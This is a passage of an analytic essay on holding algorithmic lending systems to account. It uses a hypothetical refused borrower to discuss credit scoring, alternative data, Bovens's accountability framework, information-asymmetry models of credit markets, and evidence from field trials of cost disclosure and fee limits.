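# Power asymmetry and the limits of transparency: what consumer credit research predicts about holding AI decision systems to account

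## Lending by algorithm and what accountability requires

Algorithmic accountability is the practice of making companies and public bodies answer for decisions that software makes or shapes, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. Most rules for this rely on transparency. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of public-sector policies from 20 national and local governments in which transparency was the main focus. The reasoning is that people who can see how a system makes decisions will be able to challenge the bad ones. We can check this reasoning against the long record of consumer credit. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and for much of that time US law has required them to disclose what loans cost, tell refused applicants why they were refused, and let outside examiners inspect them.

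### A refused application

Suppose a woman named Teresa applies to borrow $4,000 to repair her car, and her application takes a route that real ones take in the United States. Teresa moved to the country two years ago. She earns an hourly wage at a dental clinic, has no college degree and has never been late with her rent. She got her first credit card eleven months ago, and it is now close to its limit.

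She starts with a large bank, which pulls her file from a credit bureau, one of the companies that collect records of how people handle debt (the big three are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). These files cover the number and age of a person's accounts, how heavily the person uses them, whether they repay on time, and bad marks such as collections and bankruptcies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025). Teresa's file holds one card, which is just enough for a score from FICO, the company whose scores US lenders use most. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* lists the minimum as at least one account that has been open for six months and one that has been reported to the bureau in the past six months. Half a year ago she would have had no score. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that in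 December 2020, 2.7 percent of US adults had no score because they had no credit record, and another 9.8 percent had none because their record was too thin or too stale.

A credit score measures something narrower than many borrowers assume. As John Ulzheimer explained in VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), it estimates how likely a person is to fall 90 days or more behind on any debt in the next 24 months. It does not estimate whether the person can afford a particular loan, and the credit file does not include income. According to FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, the company builds its score by comparing people's credit behavior at two dates 24 months apart and relating what was in the earlier file to what happened later. Payment history accounts for 35 percent of the score, amounts owed for 30, length of history for 15, and new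 credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each.

Teresa's payment history is clean but short, and her nearly full card lowers her score. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) reports that all major banks set a floor of 660 or higher for unsecured personal loans (those without collateral), so if her score is 640, the bank turns her down. Rejection is fairly common. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put the rejection rate for all kinds of credit at 16.1 percent over the year to June 2026, down from 23.1 percent a year earlier.

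### What alternative data adds

Teresa then tries an online platform that advertises a look beyond the score. This means it uses alternative data, which is information from outside the standard credit file and application form. Some of this data is financial, such as overdrafts, regular deposits and rent payments. The Federal Reserve article finds financial data more promising, partly because it resembles what already goes into a score. An overdraft is something like a missed payment, and the age of a bank account something like the length of a credit history. Lenders also use nonfinancial data, such as schooling, occupation, the type of phone a person owns and online behavior. In this second group, the article warns of variables that correlate with repayment but have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness".

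Someone has to decide what such data means, and the decision can be quite improvised. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a field study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes startups that scrape applicants' text messages and use local knowledge of borrowing habits to sort what they find.

The best evidence that alternative data widens access comes from Upstart, a US lending platform whose model uses education and job history. Di Maggio and colleagues obtained Upstart's records, including those of rejected applicants, and compared its decisions with those a traditional model would have made. Borrowers whom Upstart funded despite credit scores below 640 had a 70 percent probability of rejection under the traditional model. Among Upstart's personal loans to people with scores under 700, credit scores were unrelated to default, but Upstart's own risk estimates still predicted it. The main result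 in the later journal version of their paper, *Invisible Primes*, is that Upstart approves 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates.

The 2022 version also separates the effect of the extra data from the effect of the algorithm. The traditional model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Upstart's is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Adding the extra variables to the traditional model closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the two models, and the better algorithm accounted for the rest.

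One of the study's three authors works for Upstart, which also built the traditional model, in coordination with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The exact sizes of the effects therefore deserve some caution, though a simpler model from a large bank gave results in the same direction. In the study, the people who might lose are those whom only the traditional model would accept. They tend to be older, with longer credit histories and less college education. Those who gain most have thin credit files, advanced degrees or salaried jobs.

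Teresa has the thin file and lacks the degree and the salary. The platform's model estimates her risk to be higher than the lender will accept, and she gets a second refusal. She can't tell from the screen which of these facts decided it.

### Who had a hand in the decision

At least four companies took part in that second refusal. A credit bureau supplied the file, and a separate company turned it into a score. Equifax, for example, describes the FICO Risk Score it sells as FICO's product, developed with Equifax data. The platform did most of the remaining work. Upstart says in a securities filing that its software's functions include submitting applications, verifying what applicants enter and underwriting the risk. But the lender is a bank, quite possibly one Teresa has never heard of. The rating agency KBRA names four banks that originate the loans in Upstart's marketplace program, including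 Cross River Bank and FinWise Bank.

An auditor or a regulator may also review the decision afterwards, usually as one among thousands. The auditor tests the model from outside the team that built it. The regulator supervises the bank and can order changes or bring a case. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. It also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

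It is unclear who owes Teresa an answer when the work is split up like this. US law entitles her to reasons from the lender, but the lender may know less about the model than the platform does.

### Accountability as a relation

By now Teresa has given a fairly full account of herself. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) traces the word "accountability" to this kind of reckoning. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. In modern use, the word means that the authorities are supposed to answer to the public instead.

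Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was writing about the European Union, but researchers who study algorithms have widely adopted his definition of accountability. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be informal, as when bad publicity ends a career, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still get results because a parliament can act on what they find.

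Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, but says the possibility of consequences is enough. A lender that has never paid a fine may still be accountable if the possibility of a fine makes it behave well. A low number of penalties could therefore mean either that lenders comply or that nobody is enforcing the rules.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) would count Teresa as part of a forum, because being harmed through blameworthy action almost always entitles a person to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) separates the affected public from the forum and describes three parties, with courts often settling disputes over harm. The three-party version fits lending better. Teresa can read the bank's explanation, but she cannot cross-examine the bank, fine it, or threaten to take her business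 elsewhere, because the bank has just declined it. She needs a court or a regulator to get an enforceable judgment.

Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability but says it is not enough, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, for example, Upstart compares the prices its model offers with those of a traditional model, holding approval rates equal. Upstart chose the comparison, checked the traditional model's inputs with industry participants and consultants, and estimated applicants' demographic traits from their surnames and locations because it does not collect them. These choices may all be sound, but publishing the report does not by itself oblige Upstart to answer questions about them, or expose it to any penalty if its answers are poor.

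Accounts of a lending system come in three forms that are easy to run together:

- A disclosure is information that a firm must give everyone about a product, such as the yearly cost of a loan. It is the same for Teresa as for any other customer with the same offer.
- An explanation is an account of why a system reached a particular decision, or of how it decides in general. The "score factors" that FICO delivers with each score are a simple case: a ranked list of the areas that most affected the number.
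- An audit is an examination of a system or firm by someone outside the team that built it. It can find patterns across thousands of applicants that no single applicant could see, provided the right records exist. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that on Bovens's model any record-keeping can support accountability if it lets the actor give an account to a forum.

### The case for transparency

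The case for transparency is still strong. Sometimes only the affected person can spot a mistake. If Teresa's file contained another woman's unpaid bill, the bank's model would process it like any other entry, and only Teresa would know it was wrong. An explanation can also help her qualify next time. FICO says that addressing the score factors can help the score, and being told that her card is near its limit gives Teresa something specific to work on, which a bare "declined" does not.

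A reason that means little to one applicant may also become evidence once a journalist or a court has hundreds like it. Ramesh and colleagues are skeptical of relying on transparency alone, but they give examples where it worked. Public audits of harmful facial recognition systems set off campaigns that led to regulation in the US and UK, and Twitter changed a biased image-cropping algorithm after users demanded it. Expecting to have to state their reasons probably also discourages some lenders from using variables they would be embarrassed to name, though this effect is harder to measure.

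The same researchers observe that audits and explanations depend on a critical public, supportive laws, a watchful press and companies that respond to pressure. Without these, an accurate audit or explanation may change nothing.

### Four conditions

Breaking the path from an account to a changed decision into four conditions helps in comparing credit with AI. This working list draws on Bovens, but he does not set it out in this form.

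1. The account reveals what matters. A notice that cites Teresa's short credit history fails here if her job type did most of the damage.
2. The recipient understands it. Teresa has to know what "amounts owed" refers to, and an examiner has to know what a random forest does with it.
3. The recipient can afford to act on it. A complaint takes time and may antagonize a lender whom the borrower will need again.
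4. Someone can impose a consequence. This may be the recipient, or a court or regulator to whom the recipient turns.

Bovens does not treat the burden of acting on an account as a separate question. It matters in lending because so many borrowers have little money and few other offers. The recipient of the account can also vary. An account that baffles Teresa may be clear to an auditor, so a system can fail the second condition for her and still restrain the lender through someone else.

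Credit-reporting complaints show that some conditions for accountability can hold while others weaken. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm review, reports that US consumers filed a record number of these complaints in 2025, while the CFPB largely suspended new rulemaking and enforcement in that area and dismissed six cases. Many people had evidently noticed a problem and were able to report it, but the prospect of a federal penalty had weakened.

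### What makes a platform dominant

A platform is dominant over the people it decides about when they have few alternatives, when it controls the data anyone would need to judge it, and when they would lose a lot by leaving. Dominance therefore depends on who is applying. A borrower with a score of 780 can compare several offers, so Upstart is only one of her options. Teresa, at 640, is below the minimum score at every major bank. Di Maggio and colleagues cite earlier research by Ben-David and others, which found that the average fintech lender earns higher returns on borrowers below 660 because it faces less competition for them and can charge more.

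Leaving a lending app is hard mainly for people who already have a loan. Someone whose only repayment record is with one app may have to start again elsewhere without a credit history. A person is dependent on another party if they would lose much when that party ended the relationship. Dependence can keep people quiet about bad treatment, as it did among the Indian loan-app users whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed.

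Larger lenders tend to control more of the data. A lender learns how people repay mostly from its own borrowers, so each loan improves the next prediction, and a newcomer starts with little data. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 states that "scale matters" and reports that the company's training data had passed 100 million repayment events. The company had also begun adding the outcomes of loans that past applicants took elsewhere.

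Regulators also need data from private firms, and can make mistakes when it is incomplete. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults had no credit record in 2010, and this became a standard figure. Ten years later, Kambara and Luce found that the sample of credit bureau records behind the estimate had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The corrected estimate was 13.5 million.

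## What lenders know, what borrowers know and who gains from the difference

Teresa knows things about herself that no credit bureau does, such as how secure her job is and whether a relative would cover a missed payment. The platform that turned her down has the repayment records of a great many other borrowers. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. The classic theory of credit deals mainly with the borrower's advantage, but lenders with a lot of data have an advantage of their own. In both cases, who gains from better information depends heavily on how many other lenders the borrower can turn to.

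### When the borrower knows more

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden knowledge can shrink a market or even close it. Its main example is used cars, whose quality owners know and buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p, so they won't pay p. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

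This is adverse selection, in which the terms of a deal attract the people the other side would least like to deal with. Akerlof used it to explain why insurers did not simply charge people over 65 more for medical cover. Each price increase would have left insurers with a sicker group of applicants.

In lending, the interest rate serves as the price. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) model firms that borrow to fund projects. For a household, the project can be whatever the loan makes possible, such as Teresa earning wages if she has a car to get to work.

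Suppose each loan is for 100, and lenders cannot tell two kinds of borrower apart. Half have a safe project that pays 125 with probability 0.96. The other half have a risky project that pays 150 with probability 0.80. Failed projects pay nothing, and those borrowers repay nothing. Both projects pay 120 on average.

If the lender asks for 125 back, both kinds apply. (The safe borrowers only break even, but assume they still borrow.) The lender's expected receipt per loan is

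½ × 0.96 × 125 + ½ × 0.80 × 125 = 110.

If the lender asks for 130 instead, the safe half of borrowers drops out, because no safe project pays that much. Only risky borrowers are left, and the lender's expected receipt is 0.80 × 130 = 104, which leaves it worse off than at the lower price.

Stiglitz and Weiss used this effect to explain credit rationing, in which lenders refuse people who are willing to pay a higher rate. Normally a shortage pushes the price up until supply meets demand. But a lender that expects a higher rate to lower its return will keep its rate where it is and turn away some applicants, even though they look identical to others who get loans. A higher rate also has an incentive effect. It can push a borrower towards a riskier project, because the borrower keeps whatever is left after a success and the lender bears much of the loss after a failure.

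However, if the lender charges 150, the risky half alone brings in 0.80 × 150 = 120, which is more than 110. *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model* (Arnold, 2005) proves that, in the best-known version of the model, the lender's return can dip as the rate rises but is always highest at the top rate anyone will pay, because that is the only rate at which borrowers keep nothing.

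This means that refused applicants may get a second, more expensive offer. A lender willing to accept 110 per loan could lend part of its money at 125 and the rest at 137.5, since 0.80 × 137.5 is also 110. Risky applicants would accept the second offer and safe ones could not. Arnold and Riley (2009), in the published article of the same title, conclude that rationing requires at least two loan rates, and that lenders then serve everyone willing to pay the higher one. *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model: A Comment* replies that their result assumes a single round of price competition between banks, and that the original conclusion can still hold if banks have some monopoly power.

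I don't think much hangs on this dispute for someone like Teresa.

In either version, if the lender refuses a safe borrower at 125, she finds only offers she cannot afford. The two-rate version also looks more like actual consumer credit, where people often go to more expensive lenders after banks turn them down.

### When the lender can tell borrowers apart

Now suppose a score reveals each borrower's type, and funds cost lenders 100 per loan. A lender without rivals charges each borrower the most the project can pay, which is 125 for safe borrowers and 150 for risky ones. The lender expects to receive 120 from either type, and borrowers keep nothing.

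If several lenders have the score, they bid the price down until they only cover their costs. Safe borrowers owe about 104 (100 divided by 0.96) and risky borrowers owe 125 (100 divided by 0.80). Each borrower now expects to keep 20. The score contains the same information in both markets and the projects still earn 20 more than the funds cost, but who gets that 20 depends on market power.

The table adds the same markets without a score, and one where a single lender has the score and its rivals do not.

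| Market | Repayment due, safe / risky | Safe borrower's expected gain | Risky borrower's expected gain | Lender's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lender, no score | 125 / 125 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| One lender, with score | 125 / 150 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Competing lenders, no score | 113.6 / 113.6 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Competing lenders, all with score | 104.2 / 125 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Competing lenders, one with score | just under 125 / 125 | almost 0 | 20 | almost 20 for the informed lender, 0 for the rest |

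For the single lender, the score doubles the profit per loan, and the risky borrowers pay all of the increase. (Without the score, this lender could make the same total profit by charging 150 and lending only to the risky half.) When lenders compete, the score makes each risky borrower pay about 9 more and each safe borrower about 9 less. So even in a competitive market, some borrowers have reason to dislike a more accurate score.

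The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to data-rich lenders. Akerlof describes Indian village moneylenders who charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent while the best rates at big city banks were 6 to 10 percent. A middleman who borrowed in the city to undercut the moneylenders would have lost money, because he didn't know the villagers as they did and would have attracted the borrowers least likely to repay.

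Stiglitz and Weiss sketch the same problem for banks. If a bank knows which of its customers are creditworthy and a rival offers them all a lower rate, the bank can match the offer for the good customers and let the others go. In the example, a rival that offered everyone 113.6 would win only the risky borrowers and could expect to get back about 91 from each. The rival would lose money on any offer below 125. The informed lender can therefore charge safe borrowers just under 125, however many rivals it has.

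A lender in this position has partly reversed the asymmetry in Akerlof's market, where the seller of the car has the hidden knowledge. The lender knows things that its rivals don't, and that the borrower often doesn't know either. Teresa does not know how the platform's model rates her, although she still knows more about her job and her family than the lender does. The credit bureaus also limit the lender's advantage by giving every lender much the same file. What remains private is whatever a lender's own data and model add to that file, so Upstart's remark to shareholders that "scale matters" deserves some attention.

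### What an explanation of the score would change

Suppose the score wrongly marks a safe borrower as risky. A lender without rivals asks her to repay 150, more than her project can ever earn, so she does not borrow. If an explanation helps her find the error and get it corrected, the lender asks for 125 instead. She takes the loan but expects to gain nothing from it. When lenders using the same score compete, the correction lowers her repayment from 125 to about 104 and is worth 20 to her. She therefore has good reason to dispute the error if lenders compete, but hardly any if the lender has no rivals.

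An accurate explanation of a correct score can still leave out what matters to the borrower. A lender without rivals could truthfully tell a safe borrower that her risk of default is 4 percent and list the facts behind that estimate. That risk accounts for a repayment of about 104, but she owes 125. She owes the other 21 because she lacks alternatives, which is not an input to the score.

If only one lender has the score, a notice explaining it to the borrower won't lower her price unless she can take it to rival lenders and they can verify the score. They could then bid for her without also attracting risky borrowers, and her price would fall towards 104.

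### Why lenders might disclose without a law

Lenders with good terms have a reason to advertise them, and one line of economic theory holds that this is enough to make all lenders disclose their terms. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and he may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he labels the box "at least six," a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven." A box with no label is presumably empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

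Suppose three lenders charge 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the cheapest advertises its rate. Borrowers can now infer that a lender with no advertised rate charges 30 or 40 percent, so the 30 percent lender advertises too, to avoid being mistaken for the most expensive. Borrowers can then work out that the remaining lender charges 40 percent. Economists call this process unraveling.

Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist whose customers never return. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom suggests that the same model could describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

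Unraveling alone does not make buyers better off than they would be without the product. Grossman's monopolist reveals the true quality and then charges exactly what the product is worth to the buyer. Disclosure protects the buyer from overpaying for a bad product but does not reduce the monopolist's margin.

Retail credit also breaks several of the assumptions. One is that the buyer notices when something is missing, and many borrowers don't. Ferman's *Reading the Fine Print* reports an experiment with 19,690 credit card customers in Brazil. Most responded to the interest rate on a payment plan even when it appeared only in small print, but high-risk customers responded only when the offer displayed it prominently. The result is fairly encouraging about borrowers in general, but less so about high-risk customers, who have the fewest other offers.

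Information can also be hard to communicate. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who could explain his ulcer research only by putting the patient through four years of medical school. A lender trying to explain a model with hundreds of inputs would have a similar problem. Lenders often cannot advertise a single price either, because each applicant's rate depends on their score and the final cost depends on whether they pay late. A claim of "low cost" is therefore about as hard to check as a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers.

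Grossman suggests that sellers can avoid costly explanations by guaranteeing the result. A car maker that cannot describe its build quality can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of one that refuses. The lending equivalent might be a cap on the total a borrower could owe, including fees, which would protect her even if she did not understand the fees. But the basic argument assumes that customers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas borrowers have some control over whether they pay late. A lender could refuse to offer the cap because it worries about careless borrowers, so its refusal is weaker evidence of bad terms.

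### Hidden fees

Unraveling also fails if borrowers never think about a fee, because then they aren't suspicious when an advertisement omits it. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask why a competitor would not tell them about it.

Suppose a card account costs 50 a year to run. Half the customers don't think about late fees and pay 100 a year in them. The other half know about the fees and avoid them, which takes effort they value at 10 a year. Competition drives the annual charge down to zero, because the fees from half the customers cover the cost of serving all of them. Uninformed customers therefore pay 100 a year for an account that informed customers get for 10 worth of effort.

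Now a rival launches an account that costs 50 a year and has no late fees, and pays for advertisements that explain the trap. A customer who understands the advertisement can switch and pay 50, or stay, avoid the fees from now on and give up only 10, so she stays. The rival has paid to turn another lender's profitable customer into an unprofitable one, and has gained no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

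The argument depends on how easily an informed customer can avoid the fee. Someone who forgets due dates can set a reminder, but someone who pays late because her wages have run out can do little to avoid the fee, even if she knows about it. She would pay 100 at the old lender and 50 at the honest one, so the honest lender could attract her if she does not cost much more to serve. Hidden fees on forgetful customers should therefore survive competition better than hidden fees on customers who are short of money.

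### Deliberate complexity

In the account example, every lender has the same fee schedule. *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (Carlin, 2009) models a market in which each firm chooses how complicated to make its prices. When any firm adds complexity, fewer customers understand the market. Customers who understand it buy from the cheapest firm, and the rest choose more or less at random. An expensive firm sells only to confused customers, so it gains the most from complexity.

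In Carlin's model, new competitors tend to make this worse. If a lender's price is in the middle of the range and rivals' prices vary independently, it has a one in two chance of being the cheapest when it has one rival. With nine rivals, all nine would have to charge more, which happens about once in 500 times. Its share of the confused customers falls much less, from a half to a tenth. As rivals enter, the lender therefore has less and less to gain from borrowers who understand prices.

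These models show only that competition can fail to educate borrowers. How often it fails in lending is an empirical question, and the record of mandatory cost disclosure provides some evidence.

### How better scoring widens access

So far the score has only changed who gains from loans that would probably have gone ahead anyway. The best argument for it is that it can also make new loans possible. Suppose funds cost 112 instead of 100. Without a score, competing lenders cannot lend to both kinds of borrower, because the most they can expect to get back from the mixed group is 110. They charge 140 and lend only to the risky half. Safe borrowers get no loans, even though their projects are worth 120 on average and cost only 112 to fund.

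With a score, the lenders can offer safe borrowers a repayment of about 117. Each safe borrower then expects to gain 8, and nobody is worse off, including the risky borrowers. A lender without rivals would also use the score to start lending to the safe half, but it would charge them 125 and keep the 8. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether borrowers gain.

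Stiglitz and Weiss also argue that lenders may exclude a whole group of borrowers because they struggle to tell its good risks from its bad ones, even if the group's projects are worth more in total than those of the people who do get loans. Arnold objects that in the main version of the model, lenders exclude an entire group only if its projects earn less than the funds cost, in which case a better score would not help. But the safe members of a group can still drop out while the risky ones borrow, as they do here.

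The Upstart results are encouraging because at least some of the benefit seems to have reached borrowers as lower rates. The wider literature is mixed. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) cite Einav and others and Adams and others on how default prediction helps lenders overcome adverse selection. They also cite Fuster and others, who warn that algorithmic underwriting can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups.

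### Predictions for AI lenders

If an AI lender sets rates by risk alone, two borrowers with the same predicted chance of default should pay the same rate, however many other offers each has. If it also uses market power, the borrower with fewer offers should pay more. A researcher would need the lender's own risk estimates to test this, because credit scores alone may miss real differences in risk. The higher returns that fintech lenders earn on borrowers with credit scores below 660 are consistent with market power but do not prove it.

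When rivals gain access to a lender's private repayment data, prices should fall most for that lender's safest borrowers. Better explanations given only to borrowers should affect prices much less. Data-rich lenders will probably also fight harder against sharing data with rivals than against explaining decisions to applicants.

A model that predicts default can probably also learn to predict who will pay late fees. If lenders use it that way, many of the customers who get the cheapest advertised offers will end up paying the most over a year. Comparing each customer's advertised cost with their total cost would reveal this. Lenders that advertise having no late fees should grow slowly among people who could easily avoid such fees, and faster among everyone else.

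Carlin's model predicts that as more lenders enter a market, price schedules become longer and more varied, and the most expensive lenders have the most complicated ones. AI could also help borrowers. Borrowers whose own software reads the terms and compares total costs count as informed customers in the model, so complexity should become less profitable where many borrowers use such tools.

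## What cost disclosure achieved, compared with direct limits

US law has required lenders to state the price of credit in a standard form since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The best-known figure is the annual percentage rate, or APR, which expresses interest and fees as a yearly rate so that borrowers can compare loans. Disclosure was meant to help borrowers shop around and borrow more carefully, and to make lenders compete harder. For decades there was little rigorous evidence on whether this happened. Since then, economists have run large field trials that randomly assign who gets a message, and in two cases they have compared disclosure with rules that directly limit what lenders may charge or lend. Most of the disclosures had little effect. The main exception was in payday lending, and even there direct limits had a much larger effect.

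### Seven letters to Mexican cardholders

Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, tested messages on credit card customers who seemed to need them badly. Mexico's banking commission was considering requiring banks to send personal warnings to risky cardholders, and it paired the researchers with a large bank that wanted fewer defaults. They drew 167,190 credit cards from the riskiest third of the bank's customers. These customers owed about 17,800 pesos on average, roughly twice their monthly income, at 44 percent interest. In a survey beforehand, only 3 percent claimed to know their exact rate. In a later survey, customers expected to need 13 months to pay off their debt, while the bank's data suggested 27.

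In February 2011 the bank mailed one letter each to 77,175 of these customers and nothing extra to the rest. Each letter carried one of seven messages, with the key number in roughly 50-point type.

| Message | Recipients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own interest rate | 12,900 | None on debt, late payment or account closures |
| Months needed to clear the debt at the minimum payment | 12,825 | Slightly more late payment |
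| Debt is above average for similar customers | 12,825 | None on debt |
| The same, with advice on reducing debt | 12,825 | No better than without the advice |
| Default risk is high for similar customers | 6,444 | Late payment down by 8.2 percent of its usual level |
| Default risk is low for similar customers | 6,456 | Late payment up by 7.6 percent of its usual level |
| Warning against overconfidence about repaying | 12,900 | Debt down by 0.7 percent |

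Where there were effects, they faded within a month or two. The failure of the interest rate message is the most striking result, because these customers had something to gain from it. Their bank was one of the five most expensive in the country, and the researchers estimate that the average customer could have saved around 1,800 pesos a year by moving the debt to the cheapest of Mexico's five largest banks. The two risk messages also show that accurate information can do harm, because customers who learned that they compared well with similar people started paying late more often.

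The trial measured the effect of sending a letter once, and some customers surely threw it away unread. This is still the effect that matters for policy, because a law can only make banks send letters. A bigger difficulty is that risky customers may not have been able to get a cheaper card, so their inaction doesn't necessarily mean they weren't paying attention.

### Payday loans and the adding up of fees

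A payday loan is typically for a few hundred dollars, due in one lump sum with a flat fee on the borrower's next payday. The fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed works out to an APR of over 400 percent, though it looks modest in dollars. Many borrowers can't repay the whole sum when it is due, so they pay the fee and borrow again.

Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, got a national payday lending chain to hand out cash in specially printed envelopes at 77 stores in 11 states in 2008. The design varied by store and day. One version compared the 443 percent APR of a payday loan with the rates on credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages. Another showed that borrowing $300 costs $45 in fees over two weeks and $270 over three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. A third showed how many times people typically renew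 a loan before paying it off. Some borrowers got the usual plain envelope.

The dollar version worked best. Over about the next four months, people who got it were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in a given pay period than the control group, which borrowed in 54 percent of pay periods. This is a fall of about 11 percent. The other two versions reduced the average amount borrowed, but their effect on whether people borrowed at all was less certain.

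A follow-up survey suggests why disclosing the cost in dollars might work better than disclosing a yearly rate. Many borrowers who guessed at the APR gave a figure close to the fee per $100, such as 17 percent. Someone who thinks a payday loan costs 17 percent a year will think it costs about as much as a credit card.

Only 1,441 of the 6,538 borrowers whom the clerks asked agreed to take part, and the researchers saw only this chain's records, so some people may have borrowed from another lender instead. The effect was just as large at stores with few or no competitors nearby, but very few participants used those stores. The joint effect of the three messages on whether people borrowed falls just short of statistical significance, and the trial can't firmly establish that showing the cost in dollars works better than showing the APR. On its own, the trial would be a promising result that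 needed repeating, and the state of Texas later repeated it on millions of dollars of real lending.

### Savers who ignored free money

Trials with borrowers are hard to judge because nobody knows how much each person ought to borrow. A person who pays down a credit card may end up overdrawn at the bank, for example. Savings accounts avoid most of this problem. Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, worked with the UK's financial regulator and five firms to tell savers about better rates, including one on an equivalent account at the same firm. Savers had almost no reason not to switch, since it took 15 minutes on average and would have earned the typical customer about $190 in the first year.

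Across more than 124,000 customers, the average disclosure raised the share who switched from 8.7 to 9.5 percent. A clear comparison on the front page of a letter raised switching from 3 to 6 percent in one trial, while in another trial information that was not on the front page had no effect. Well-timed emails and texts added 4 to 5 percentage points. The largest gain came from a form that customers only had to sign and send back, which raised switching from 3 to 12 percent. The form mainly made switching easier, rather than telling people more about interest rates.

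In surveys, savers underestimated how much they could gain from switching and overestimated how long it would take. Many said this was why they had ignored the letter, so they didn't read the information that could have corrected them.

### The CARD Act: fee limits and repayment warnings in one law

In 2009 Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act (CARD Act), which limited certain fees and required a new disclosure. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, studied both parts with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which the same bank departments issue to people screened on the same credit scores. Fees on the two kinds of card had moved together before the law, so if they diverged when it took effect, the law was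 probably the cause.

From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to this in advance. Over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero. From August 2010, a late fee could not exceed $25, or $35 if the customer had recently paid late before, and income from late fees fell too. For customers with credit scores under 660, total fees fell by 5.3 percent of the balance, or about $58 per account per year. Customers with higher scores saved less than $8. Scaled up to all US card debt, the saving is $11.9 billion a year.

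Much of this money had come from people in financial difficulty. Before the law, customers with credit scores below 620 paid more in fees than in interest, and they were the banks' most profitable group relative to what they owed. A borrower like Teresa, with a score of 640 and a card close to its limit, would have been among those who gained most.

The law's main disclosure was a box on the monthly statement showing how long the debt would last if the customer paid only the minimum, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of customers paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the most this could have saved borrowers by assuming that everyone who responded would otherwise have paid nothing. Each would then save about $24 a year in interest, for a national total of $57 million. The fee limits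 saved borrowers about 200 times that maximum.

A defender of disclosure could reply that the box was a weak attempt, since its wording was neutral and people who bank online rarely open the statement that contains it. The UK regulator therefore tested a stronger disclosure. *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) reports on trials with 183,441 cardholders. Some of them saw a large colored graphic that participants in early research called "shocking", along with a recommendation to pay faster and directions for setting up a fixed automatic payment. A £1,000 debt takes eighteen and a half years to clear at the minimum payment, which shrinks as the debt does, but about five years at a fixed £25 a month.

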